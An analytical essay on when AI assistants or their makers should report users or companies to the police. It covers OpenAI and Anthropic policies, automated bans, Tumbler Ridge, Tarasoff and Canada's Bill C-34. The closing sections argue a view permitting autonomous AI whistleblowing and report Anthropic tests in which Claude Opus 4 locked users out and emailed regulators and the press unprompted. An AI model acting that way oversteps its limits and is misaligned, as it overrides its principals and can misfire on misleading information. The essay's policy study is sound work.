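OpenAI calls the Spec a "living document" in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) and has since revised it. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a version organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged." The new version adds that a model should not get around a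 prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." Both additions fit the old rule on reporting. For example, an assistant that asked another AI agent to email the police would plainly be acting indirectly.

Microsoft's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page draft meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and the company is asking for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). It requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An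 assistant without permission to contact outsiders would therefore have to leave the manager unwarned, even if it was confident that he was in danger.

Anthropic and OpenAI give different kinds of reasons, which affects how long their rules are likely to last. Anthropic's reasons are mostly about present conditions. If Claude's judgment became reliable and the police had a proper way to receive reports from AI systems, most of those reasons would no longer apply. OpenAI's main reason, that enforcing the law is not the model's job, would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. OpenAI can still change its rule, because "root" only describes which instructions take precedence in a conversation and doesn't limit what the company may write in the next version.

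The documents protect users' privacy more clearly from other people than from the company that runs the assistant. The constitution lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the things Claude should weigh, and bars businesses that build on Claude from turning it against users' basic interests. OpenAI's Model Spec commits the company to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI" and rules out using its models for mass surveillance. OpenAI evidently thinks scanning chats for violations is compatible with both commitments.

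This division of labor is more complicated when an employer provides the assistant. Suppose the man had typed his sentence before he was fired, into an assistant that his employer had instructed to pass threats to the security department. Anthropic's exception for designated channels could cover that. OpenAI's rule forbids the model from having enforcement as its own goal, but the model may still follow a business customer's instructions, which outrank the user's. The man's employer would then be the company that decides, and it knows him, may dislike him and can fire him.

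### Which steps need a person

Staff can't read every chat, so automated systems have to act without human review in some cases. A natural rule is that they may take reversible steps, but a person must decide on severe or permanent ones. Existing practice mostly follows this rule, though some cases don't fit it well.

Claude's ability to end a conversation fits this view well. Anthropic gave it to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its consumer apps in August 2025, for rare cases in which a user stays abusive or keeps making harmful requests after Claude has repeatedly tried to redirect the conversation. The user can't send more messages in that chat, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. No person needs to approve the decision, since so little depends on it. Anthropic presented the feature as an experiment and introduced it mainly out of concern for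 the model's possible welfare, not to protect the public. It also told Claude not to end a chat if the user might be about to harm themselves or someone else.

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 plan, which has nearly the opposite trigger, a fixation on violence. If the fired man wrote about his manager night after night, ChatGPT might close the conversation, while Claude, under its 2025 instructions, would keep it open if he seemed about to act.

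Ending the chat and continuing it are both defensible policies. A long conversation can feed an obsession, and an assistant that keeps replying may make a plan feel more real to the user. But a man who has just written that he will be waiting at the side door may have nobody else to talk to. He can open a new chat in the morning, but by then he has lost the hour in which somebody might have calmed him down. OpenAI could measure the effects of ending chats, but as Rijo points out, it has not committed to publishing even how many it ends.

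Downgrading means giving a user a less capable model, or less detailed answers, because a request looks dangerous. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used classifiers to block content related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes flagged ordinary conversations, and let users continue an interrupted chat with the older Sonnet 4, which it considered less risky. In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting some requests from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2 because they looked like a cybersecurity risk. People who do security work could regain full access by verifying their identity.

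Both arrangements suit requests that could be either innocent or criminal. A security consultant testing a bank's network with the bank's permission asks for much the same code as someone trying to break into it illegally. A classifier can't detect that permission, but the consultant can prove who she is, and until she does, the answers she gets are only somewhat worse.

She can't appeal the downgrade unless she knows about it. If the answers just got worse, she might blame herself or the model. The constitution forbids Claude to hand over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise, because that would be dishonest. It would be odd if a company could do the same thing to its users through a separate system. Telling users could help an attacker, who would know to rephrase a request that triggered the classifier until a version got through. That may justify being vague about which words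 triggered it, but it hardly justifies hiding the downgrade.

In June 2025, OpenAI described its safeguards for biology. Monitors block a suspicious answer immediately, further automated checks follow, and people review the case where necessary. The company may then suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. The block has to come first because a review is too late if the assistant has already explained how to make a pathogen more contagious. So the reasons for letting a machine act alone include the harm that waiting could cause, as well as the reversibility of the action.

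The two can be weighed against each other. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *H* the harm a dangerous user could do before a person looks at the case, and *C* the cost to an innocent user of being stopped for the same time. Acting immediately is better than waiting if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If one flag in a hundred is right, acting on flags is justified only when *H* is more than 99 times *C*. Preventing help with a biological weapon easily passes that test, since a wrongly flagged virologist loses only an afternoon. Banning the fired man may not pass, because he can be just as angry without ChatGPT. The damage a police referral does to an innocent person doesn't end when a reviewer finally reads the chat, because nobody can undo a visit from armed officers. A person should therefore review the chat before the police are called, and there is usually time for the hour this takes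 when the threat is for tomorrow evening.

Suspension is harder to classify because its severity depends on how much the user relies on the service and how quickly someone answers the appeal. A day without ChatGPT, as in OpenAI's 24-hour pause for users who seek sexualized material of children, is an annoyance to most people. But if a small firm has built its booking system on Claude and an automated system suspends its account because of one customer's messages, the firm could lose a week's income that a later apology would not restore. A company could reasonably let an automated system suspend an account for a day and require a person to approve anything longer.

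Reports of child sexual abuse material seem to be an exception to the rule. They can lead to an arrest, yet most start with an automated file match, which leaves a reviewer little to interpret. Whether a person viewed the file can still matter legally. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google had reported after an automated match, because no Google employee had viewed them. Other appeals courts have been more permissive about such searches.

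### Whether the reviewer really decides

A rule that a person must decide is worth little if the person approves whatever the machine suggests. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. Green also argued that requiring oversight can make matters worse by making a flawed system seem safe.

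From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. The state's own review later found that about 85 percent of the accusations made by the computer alone were wrong, as were about 44 percent of those in which a person had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what the staff contributed. They may have prevented many errors, but they still let many through.

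Reviewers of chats also have reasons to accept the machine's judgment. They see the fired man's case only after a system has marked him as a possible danger. If they dismiss the flag and he kills someone, a minister may ask why, but the public will probably never hear of it if they refer him and he turns out to be harmless. Tumbler Ridge must have strengthened this pressure to refer.

The number of bans adds to the problem. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 650 people working eight-hour days without a day off. Many of these bans presumably need no reading, such as those for using Claude from an unsupported country. But a company that promised a careful human decision before every ban would need a very large staff or have to ban far fewer accounts.

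European law has tried to deal with token human review. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Data protection authorities have advised that a company can't avoid this restriction by having an employee routinely approve the output; the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. For online platforms such as social networks, the Digital Services Act allows automated removals but requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. Reviewing complaints takes less work than reviewing every decision in advance. It works well enough for deleted posts, but would not work for referrals to the police, because the user may not learn of one until the police arrive.

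To make the review more than a formality, companies could show reviewers the conversation before the score, or mix in cases already known to be harmless and count how many the reviewers wrongly confirm as harmful. For referrals, a second person could judge the case without knowing what the first decided. Outsiders could learn a good deal from the share of flags that reviewers dismiss. If reviewers dismissed almost none, either the classifier would be extraordinarily good or the reviewers would be adding little. OpenAI's April post describes dismissal as a possible outcome, but the company has not published how often it happens.

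### A company judging its own customers

The Model Spec of October 2025 acknowledges OpenAI's own stake. One of its three aims for the company's models is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm." The clause that stops ChatGPT from acting as an enforcer also stops it from pursuing revenue for OpenAI, but no such clause binds the company's staff. Moving the decision from the assistant to the company therefore gives it to an organization that has to consider revenue, lawsuits and press coverage.

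These interests can conflict. Fear of blame after an attack gives a company reason to report doubtful cases, while fear of losing customers' trust gives it reason to report few people and say little about it. A company may also hesitate longer before suspending a business with ten thousand employees than before banning a man who pays 20 dollars a month. It would be hard for outsiders to tell which interest had driven a decision. OpenAI's promised safety reports may help, but Rijo observes that the company has committed only to sharing "meaningful findings" and will itself decide what is meaningful.

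Defenders of this view can fairly say that banks and hospitals also judge the people who pay them. Society permits this because regulators inspect these institutions, courts hear complaints, and staff risk their licenses. Reviewers at AI companies face fewer outside checks. Meta, which owns Facebook, created an Oversight Board in 2020 that can overturn its decisions on posts and accounts. An AI company could set up a similar board for bans. It could also let an independent auditor read a sample of referrals, including cases its staff decided not to report.

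Such a board could give the fired man his account back next month, but it could not rule on a referral before six o'clock tomorrow. The company would still make that decision alone, unless a law specified what to do.

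## The view that serious threats must be reported

A law could settle in advance whether to report the threat. Under the third view, once a company's staff believe the fired man will be waiting at the side door with a gun, they must tell the police, and a regulator or a court can punish the company if they don't.

Supporters of such a duty argue that a company has its own interests to protect and only some of the relevant information. OpenAI might have ten evenings of the man's furious messages, and the police a record of his gun, but neither would know what the other has. Each company also sets its own threshold for reporting, so the manager's safety depends on which assistant the man uses. These arguments would apply to any company, but most of the political pressure for a duty comes from one case.

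### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the account broke the usage policies and whether to refer it to the police, as O'Leary told Canada's AI minister. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it.

On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant, and then herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

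Two weeks later, the minister called OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. Within days, O'Leary sent a letter admitting that OpenAI would refer the account under its newer, looser criteria and promising Canadian police a direct contact at the company. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago," so that work seems to have begun before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in use by the time of the shooting, OpenAI had apparently not applied them to accounts it had already banned. A legal duty could require companies to recheck banned accounts whenever their criteria change.

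Altman later apologized to the community for OpenAI's failure to alert the police. The victims' families had meanwhile begun suing OpenAI in federal court in Northern California, where the company has its headquarters. After the first seven suits, school staff and former students filed 30 more in early September, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, which he called inexcusable, The Canadian Press reported in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

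OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes its argument that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools. If the court agreed, the dispute would move to Canada without a ruling on whether OpenAI should have called the police. OpenAI has addressed that question more directly in Florida, where a woman is suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues there that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

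On September 21, British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco. The province accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. It also alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, Law360 reports in *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

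If that allegation is true, the people who reviewed the account were right and their superiors overruled them, so a legal duty would have given the reviewers grounds to insist on a report. If the staff found no "credible and imminent planning," as O'Leary's letter states, a duty with the same threshold would have changed nothing. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is true, because neither OpenAI nor the authorities had published the messages when Lior (2026) discussed the case in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* in April. No one can know what the police would have done with a referral eight months before the attack.

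### What *Tarasoff* required of therapists

The usual legal model for a duty to report comes from a murder in California. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later he killed her.

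Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an intended victim once they determine, or should have determined by the standards of their profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Reasonable care could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The court let the claim against the therapists proceed but rejected the one against the campus police, who had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff.

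The psychologist had told the police, so a duty to do only that would not have saved her. California's statute now protects a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit it and four that have no such rule. However, a study of homicides after states adopted these duties raises doubts about whether they save lives.

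People in the United States generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from somebody else. A passenger who overhears a murder plot on a train may keep quiet. The court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with the patient, and it is debatable whether an AI company has one with its users. OpenAI can read the fired man's messages and close his account, so it knows more about him and has more control over him than the passenger does with the plotters. But it has hundreds of millions of users and has never met him. Lior thinks the duty could extend to AI companies, partly because users' chats have weaker legal protection than therapy, so there is less confidentiality to override. Altman's proposed AI privilege would have the awkward side effect of making it easier to argue that the company has a therapist's duties too, because the law would be treating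 chats more like therapy.

The standard of professional judgment applies less well to chat reviewers. A court can compare a therapist's decision with what a competent colleague would have done, but chat reviewers have no license or body of accepted practice, and they don't meet the person they are judging. The experts OpenAI consults can help, but Lior points out that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence.

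Not every threat has an identifiable victim. The fired man has one manager, whom the police could find quickly, but the Tumbler Ridge attacker may not have mentioned a target. American courts have disagreed about threats without an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said that he would kill some child in the neighborhood if he was released. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a boy within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because the threat had not identified a particular child. In *Lipari v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.*, decided the same year, a psychiatric patient had fired a shotgun into a crowded nightclub. A federal court in Nebraska held that a therapist could be liable if the danger to a class of people was foreseeable.

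If the British Columbia suits move to Canada, *Tarasoff* will not bind the court there. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case about a man who planned to kill sex workers in Vancouver, Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist working for the defense to reveal the danger. The court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk was of death or serious injury, and whether it was imminent. It did not decide whether the psychiatrist had to reveal the danger.

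It is also unclear when an AI company knows of a threat. According to Lior, a father's lawsuit against Google alleges that automated systems flagged his son's Gemini account 38 times in five weeks before the son killed himself, and that Google never restricted the account. If an automated flag counts as knowledge, a large company knows of more threats than its staff could read, but if only human review counts, the company can avoid its duty by employing fewer reviewers. Lior favors a narrow duty for conversations that automated systems flag, and considers Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward because people had also reviewed the account.

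### Reports the law already requires

The US duty to report child sexual abuse material is an example of a mandatory rule. An online provider must report an apparent offense once it has actual knowledge of it, and the largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report and $1 million for later ones. The statute does not require anyone to search for the material. If a provider learns that an offense may be planned or imminent, it is allowed to report it but does not have to.

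That distinction makes the statute a poor precedent for threats of violence. An illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, but the fired man's sentence about his manager is probably not a crime, and its importance depends on what he does next.

Federal law mostly permits reports of violent threats rather than requiring them. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. Courts have not settled how far the Act covers AI assistants. California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are meant to simulate a relationship with the user. These laws require operators to refer users who talk of suicide or self-harm to crisis services, but do not require them to call the police about someone who threatens others.

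The European Union goes further. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has taken place or is likely to. It is unsettled whether an AI assistant is a hosting service, so the company might have to report the man's plan if he saved it in an online document but not if he typed it into a chat.

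### Canada's Bill C-34

Eby called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. Canada's federal government responded on June 10, 2026, with Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026). The bill covers social media, age checks and chatbots, but does not require any company to report a threat to the police.

It would instead create a Digital Safety Commission, which would have to issue guidelines on when operators *should* notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what information to send and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This is a low bar, because reasonable suspicion in Canadian law requires only a possibility, and here the possibility is of a risk. The wording doesn't require the harm to be imminent either,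 although the Commission could add that requirement. Before issuing the guidelines, the Commission would have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, and give the Privacy Commissioner its reasons if it rejected a recommendation.

Each operator of a large chatbot service would also have to file a safety plan. The plan would describe the criteria and processes, "if any," that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police. It would also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. A company could therefore comply by stating that it has no criteria and reports nobody. The published version would have to leave out the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation, so the public would learn how often a company reports people but little about whether the reports were justified.

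Section 51 is more demanding. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. This would clearly apply to the man with the gun, though it may or may not apply to his first sentence, that the manager is going to pay.

Parliament would later revisit whether to make notification compulsory. The minister must order a review of the law within three years of the review provision taking effect, and every five years after that. The report must analyze how well companies' voluntary measures work and recommend whether to require notification.

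Serious breaches of the law could bring fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue or 20 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). The lawyer Barry Sookman notes that the bill creates no general right to sue over online harms, so victims would still have to sue under ordinary negligence law. In a negligence case, they could cite the Commission's guidelines as evidence of what a careful company does, so the guidelines might matter more than the word "should" suggests.

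The bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee on December 5, 2026. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that amendments would follow in the new year. The government has a majority, and howardalaw expects the main arguments to be about the minimum age for social media and the definition of hate speech. After the bill passes, Cabinet must still set up the Commission and decide how many users a service needs before the rules apply to it.

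### Where to set the threshold

Some proposals borrow from banking. US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction, usually above $5,000, involves a crime. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, where investigators can search it alongside reports from other banks. The law protects the bank from being sued for reporting and forbids it from telling the customer about the report.

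A similar agency for AI companies could notice that someone OpenAI had banned was now asking Claude the same questions. It could also employ specialists, whereas a small-town police station might receive one such report in ten years. But a bank normally has 30 days to file a report, which would be too slow if a user was threatening to attack a manager after work tomorrow. The agency would also have a database of angry people, most of whom had done nothing.

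Another idea is to involve somebody other than the police. *Between 988 and 911*, a framework from New York University, is named after the US numbers for the suicide and crisis line and for emergencies. Many users who worry a reviewer fall between the two, because they need more than a phone number on a screen but there is no emergency to justify sending armed officers. A company could pass such a case to a local crisis team or to a threat-assessment team, in which police, clinicians and sometimes schools work together to keep a person from becoming violent. But many places have no such team, and a company in San Francisco may not know which ones do.

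The table compares the main options.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who decides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's criteria in June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | Company staff | Police |
| OpenAI's looser criteria | Signs of imminent violence, even without a stated target, means or time | Company staff, with experts in difficult cases | Police |
| A duty like California's for therapists | A serious threat against an identifiable victim | The professional; a court may review it later | The victim and the police |
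| Guidelines under Bill C-34 | Circumstances the Commission will set, starting from reasonable suspicion of a risk | Company staff, who may decline | The RCMP |
| Reports like those of banks | Suspicion | Company staff, under a legal duty | A central agency |
| A step short of the police | Worrying behavior without an emergency | Company staff, ideally with a clinician | A crisis or threat-assessment team |

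The man who names the side door and the hour would probably meet any of the thresholds for telling the police, but they would lead to different decisions about the angry sentence he typed on the first night. OpenAI's staff would have dismissed it under the 2025 criteria, and might refer it under the looser ones if his other chats were bad enough. Under a rule modeled on banking, they would probably report it to be safe. Angry sentences must be far more common than finished plans, so the choice of threshold mostly affects people who have typed the first but not the second.

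Who receives the report also matters. A low threshold is easier to defend if a report leads to a call from a social worker than if it leads to a police raid. Someone who wants OpenAI to act on weaker evidence could therefore accept a gentler response and reserve the police for cases where the user has a plan or a weapon.

### Transparency instead of a duty

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist makes the best-known case against compulsory reporting in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban alone. But he distinguishes rules about what a chatbot may tell people from rules that make a company monitor what people tell it. The second kind would be hard to confine to chatbots, because technology companies also carry people's emails and text messages and store their documents. The same reasoning would cover almost everything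 anyone writes.

Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and disclose each year how many users they report to the police. If a published standard turned out to be too strict, the government could develop a uniform one. In *Everything All At Once*, Geist (2026) credits Bill C-34 with largely adopting this approach, though he thinks the bill leaves too much to future regulations.

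Supporters of a duty to report can answer that publishing a bad standard doesn't improve it. OpenAI says its staff applied the standard they had in June 2025. If that standard had been public, the people of Tumbler Ridge would have learned from it only that the company did not report accounts like that one. Geist could reply that experts who read the standard might have criticized it in time. Perhaps, but someone would have had to notice the flaw before an attack exposed it.

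Transparency has the practical advantage that it can come before a legal threshold for reporting. Outsiders know little about how many doubtful cases the companies see or what share they report, so a legislature that set a threshold now would be guessing. If companies disclosed this information first, the Canadian review could use several years of figures. Meanwhile, companies would go on deciding for themselves what to report, which is a drawback if their thresholds are wrong.

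### When only silence is punished

A company that must report threats has to think about what each mistake would cost it. Let *p* be the chance that a user will carry out an attack, *L* what the company would pay if it kept quiet and he did, and *r* what it costs the company to send a report. A company that cares only about money will report whenever

*pL* > *r*.

If *L* is $50 million and *r* is $100, it pays to report anyone whose chance of attacking is above one in 500,000. The formula leaves out the harm to an innocent man when police arrive at his door, because the company doesn't bear it.

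US financial institutions have a duty to report suspicious activity, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023. In a 2018 survey of its members, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of about 4 percent of their reports. The institute wants lighter rules, and investigators may use a report without telling the bank, so the figure probably understates the reports' value. But *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2011) explains why reports could become less useful as fines rise. A bank that fears a fine reports weaker and weaker suspicions, until investigators can no longer tell which ones it took seriously.

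The same could happen with threats, and the next real plan might then go unread among many angry messages. Bill C-34 has no fine for failing to notify the police, but some critics fear a similar effect. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which a Canadian civil liberties group republished from The Epoch Times, objects that the bill doesn't define which crisis service is "appropriate" and that the term could include the RCMP.

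Takáts suggests lower fines and a charge for each report. A legislature could also require a named reviewer to sign each report and give reasons, and protect the company from lawsuits only if the reviewer had read the conversation. It could make the company liable for not reporting only when its own staff had concluded that a threat was serious. California similarly limits therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. These changes would reduce the pressure to report everyone, but they would also weaken the duty, and a narrow enough version might not have covered Tumbler Ridge.

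### Compelled searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government. It generally does not apply when OpenAI, a private company, scans chats on its own service for its own reasons, but it does apply if the government makes OpenAI scan them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches. It included even tests that federal rules permitted but did not require, because the government had encouraged them and wanted to share the results.

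Appeals courts have upheld the duty to report child sexual abuse material against this objection, largely because the statute requires providers to report what they find but does not require them to search. A law that made AI companies scan every chat for threats would not have that defense. It would amount to a search of millions of people without a warrant or any reason to suspect them. Courts might also exclude the resulting evidence, which could allow someone who had planned a murder to escape conviction.

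A US law would probably have to apply only to what a company already knows, so a company could reduce what it has to report by looking less. Lior expects that courts would not accept deliberate blindness. But if a court can punish a company for failing to look, the company is under legal pressure to search, and defendants will argue that the state is compelling the search. *Tarasoff* raises the same problem, since it covers what a therapist *should* have determined. That standard is less intrusive in therapy, because the therapist is already listening to the patient.

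Defenders of a duty to report have two good replies. The first is that a report that stops a shooting has served its purpose even if a court later excludes the evidence and the prosecution fails. This is right about emergencies, but it does not make an unconstitutional search lawful. The second is that the large companies already scan for business reasons and would be unlikely to stop, given the press coverage they would face after the next attack. A duty limited to cases that a human reviewer has judged serious would therefore still reach most of the users it is meant for. Bill C-34 takes a similar precaution by stating that nothing in it requires operators to search proactively for harmful content.

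### The same duty under a repressive government

OpenAI and Anthropic serve users in many countries, and a government that jails its critics can call those critics a threat to public safety. China's 2015 counterterrorism law already requires internet providers to report terrorist and extremist content to the police, and officials in Xinjiang have treated ordinary Muslim religious practice as extremism. If a foreign company has built a system for finding dangerous users and reporting them to the police, such a government only has to demand that the company use a different definition of "dangerous."

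Companies have helped repressive governments even without a duty to report. In 2004, Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed details of a censorship order to a website abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The authorities had to know about the email before they could ask who had sent it, whereas a duty to report would have required Yahoo to tell them about it.

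Supporters reply that China did not need a Canadian example to write its law, and that democracies should not give up a useful rule because dictators might abuse a similar one. A statute limited to death and serious injury could also protect users by forbidding companies from reporting anything less serious. But that protection would last only as long as the limits did. In 2024, Congress widened the US duty to report child abuse material to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement. It had good reasons to do so, and legislators will have good reasons to widen a duty to report violence too.

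Existing scanning systems create much of this danger, whether or not any democracy makes reporting compulsory. A company can reduce it by reporting only to police in countries whose courts it trusts, as long as the other countries still let it operate.

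## The view that an assistant may report grave wrongdoing on its own

Suppose the company that fired the man makes infant formula. His old manager uses an AI assistant to keep the plant's records, and the assistant comes across test results that show dangerous levels of lead in formula already on sale. It also finds emails in which the directors agree to delete the results and keep shipping. The fourth view permits autonomous reporting, which means the assistant may write to the food safety authority without permission from the manager, his employer or the assistant's developer.

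The other views give the babies little protection. If the assistant refuses to delete the results, the manager can delete them himself. The AI company's staff will probably never see the conversation, because their classifiers are built to detect things like violence and weapons, and a request to tidy a spreadsheet resembles neither. A legal duty to report covers only what the staff know, so it doesn't apply if they never see the conversation. Apart from the assistant, everyone who knows about the results has decided to keep quiet.

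Defenders of the view argue that silence would make the assistant complicit, because it has already helped by filing the test results and perhaps drafting letters to the supermarkets. A human clerk who had done the same would get little credit for merely declining to work on the spreadsheet.

People generally admire employees who speak out about grave wrongdoing. In the 1960s, Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, learned that the agency was leaving hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to study the disease. He complained to his superiors twice, but they continued the study. In 1972 he gave the story to a reporter, and the study ended within months. Hardly anyone now thinks he was wrong to break his employer's confidence. If an employee may do this, critics of this view have to explain why an assistant with the same evidence may not.

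The case also gives reason for caution. Buxtun knew the agency from the inside and went to the press only after it had shown for years that it would not stop. An assistant may have seen the file for less than a minute. Even if it can tell that the directors' emails are damning, it can hardly know that nobody else will act.

### Reporting a company and reporting a user

Slavkovik and colleagues give the most careful academic defense of whistleblowing by machines, but it is narrower than it might seem. They begin with the ethicist Peter Jubb's definition of whistleblowing. For Jubb, a whistleblower has privileged access to an organization's information and chooses to disclose serious wrongdoing under that organization's control to an outsider who may be able to correct it. The fired man is not an organization, so telling the police about him would not count as whistleblowing.

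Slavkovik and colleagues argue that in some contexts an AI agent has a duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing by its "producer," the organization that makes or deploys it. One of their examples is the consent banner on a website. Researchers have found sites collecting data from visitors who had not agreed to it. A banner with a whistleblowing function would first notify the producer that the site was ignoring people's choices. If nothing changed, it would notify an auditor, and eventually the users and regulators.

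Reporting a user reverses this. The company already knows far more about the user than the user knows about the company, and the report takes away some of the little privacy the user has. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore treat disclosure about a user as an exception to confidentiality, which needs its own justification. Their formal definition of protected whistleblowing excludes it, partly "to avoid 'random snitching.'" The paper gives a good argument for letting an assistant report the formula maker, but none for letting it report the man with the grudge.

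In a workplace, a report on the business can be hard to separate from a report on the user. The formula maker deploys the assistant and the manager uses it, so one letter to the food safety authority could expose both. The assistant could send the test results and the directors' emails and leave out what the manager told it about his own worries. But if he owned the plant and ran it alone, any report on the business would also be a report on him.

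### Claude Opus 4's letter to the regulators

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes the company's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 before their release that May, turned this philosophical question into a public argument. Testers placed Opus 4 in simulated workplaces where its users were doing something egregiously wrong. They gave it a command line (a text interface for controlling a computer) and standing instructions that included a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly." Under these conditions, the model frequently locked users out of systems it could access or sent bulk emails to the media and law enforcement.

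In the transcript that Anthropic published, Opus 4 manages information for a fictional drug company. Its instructions are to follow its conscience, even where this conflicts with routine procedures. A simulated employee asks a simple question only loosely related to any fraud. While looking into it, the model finds that executives plan to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators and to report three patients' deaths as unrelated to the drug. Before the employee writes again, the model emails the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the health department's inspector general, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organization ProPublica. It warns that the company will soon destroy the data, offers to testify, and signs as "AI Assistant, Clinical Data Analyst."

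Anthropic called such intervention "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that it could misfire if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information. It advised customers to be careful with instructions of this kind. Earlier models had done similar things, but less readily. Anthropic ran a classifier over 414 transcripts of automated tests and found 58 cases in which Opus 4 took a surprising, high-impact action that nobody had directly asked for, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 for Sonnet 4. These counts include all kinds of drastic action, and whistleblowing may be a small part of them.

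The public heard about it mainly from Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who posted on X that the model would contact the press and regulators about something "egregiously immoral." VentureBeat reported that one developer asked why people would use such tools when language models commonly mistake spicy mayo recipes for something dangerous, and that another said he would never give the model access to his computer. Bowman deleted the post, explaining that the behavior "isn't a new Claude feature and it's not possible in normal usage," and that it appeared only in tests that gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. VentureBeat, which had first called the behavior a feature, corrected its article to say that Anthropic had not designed it intentionally.

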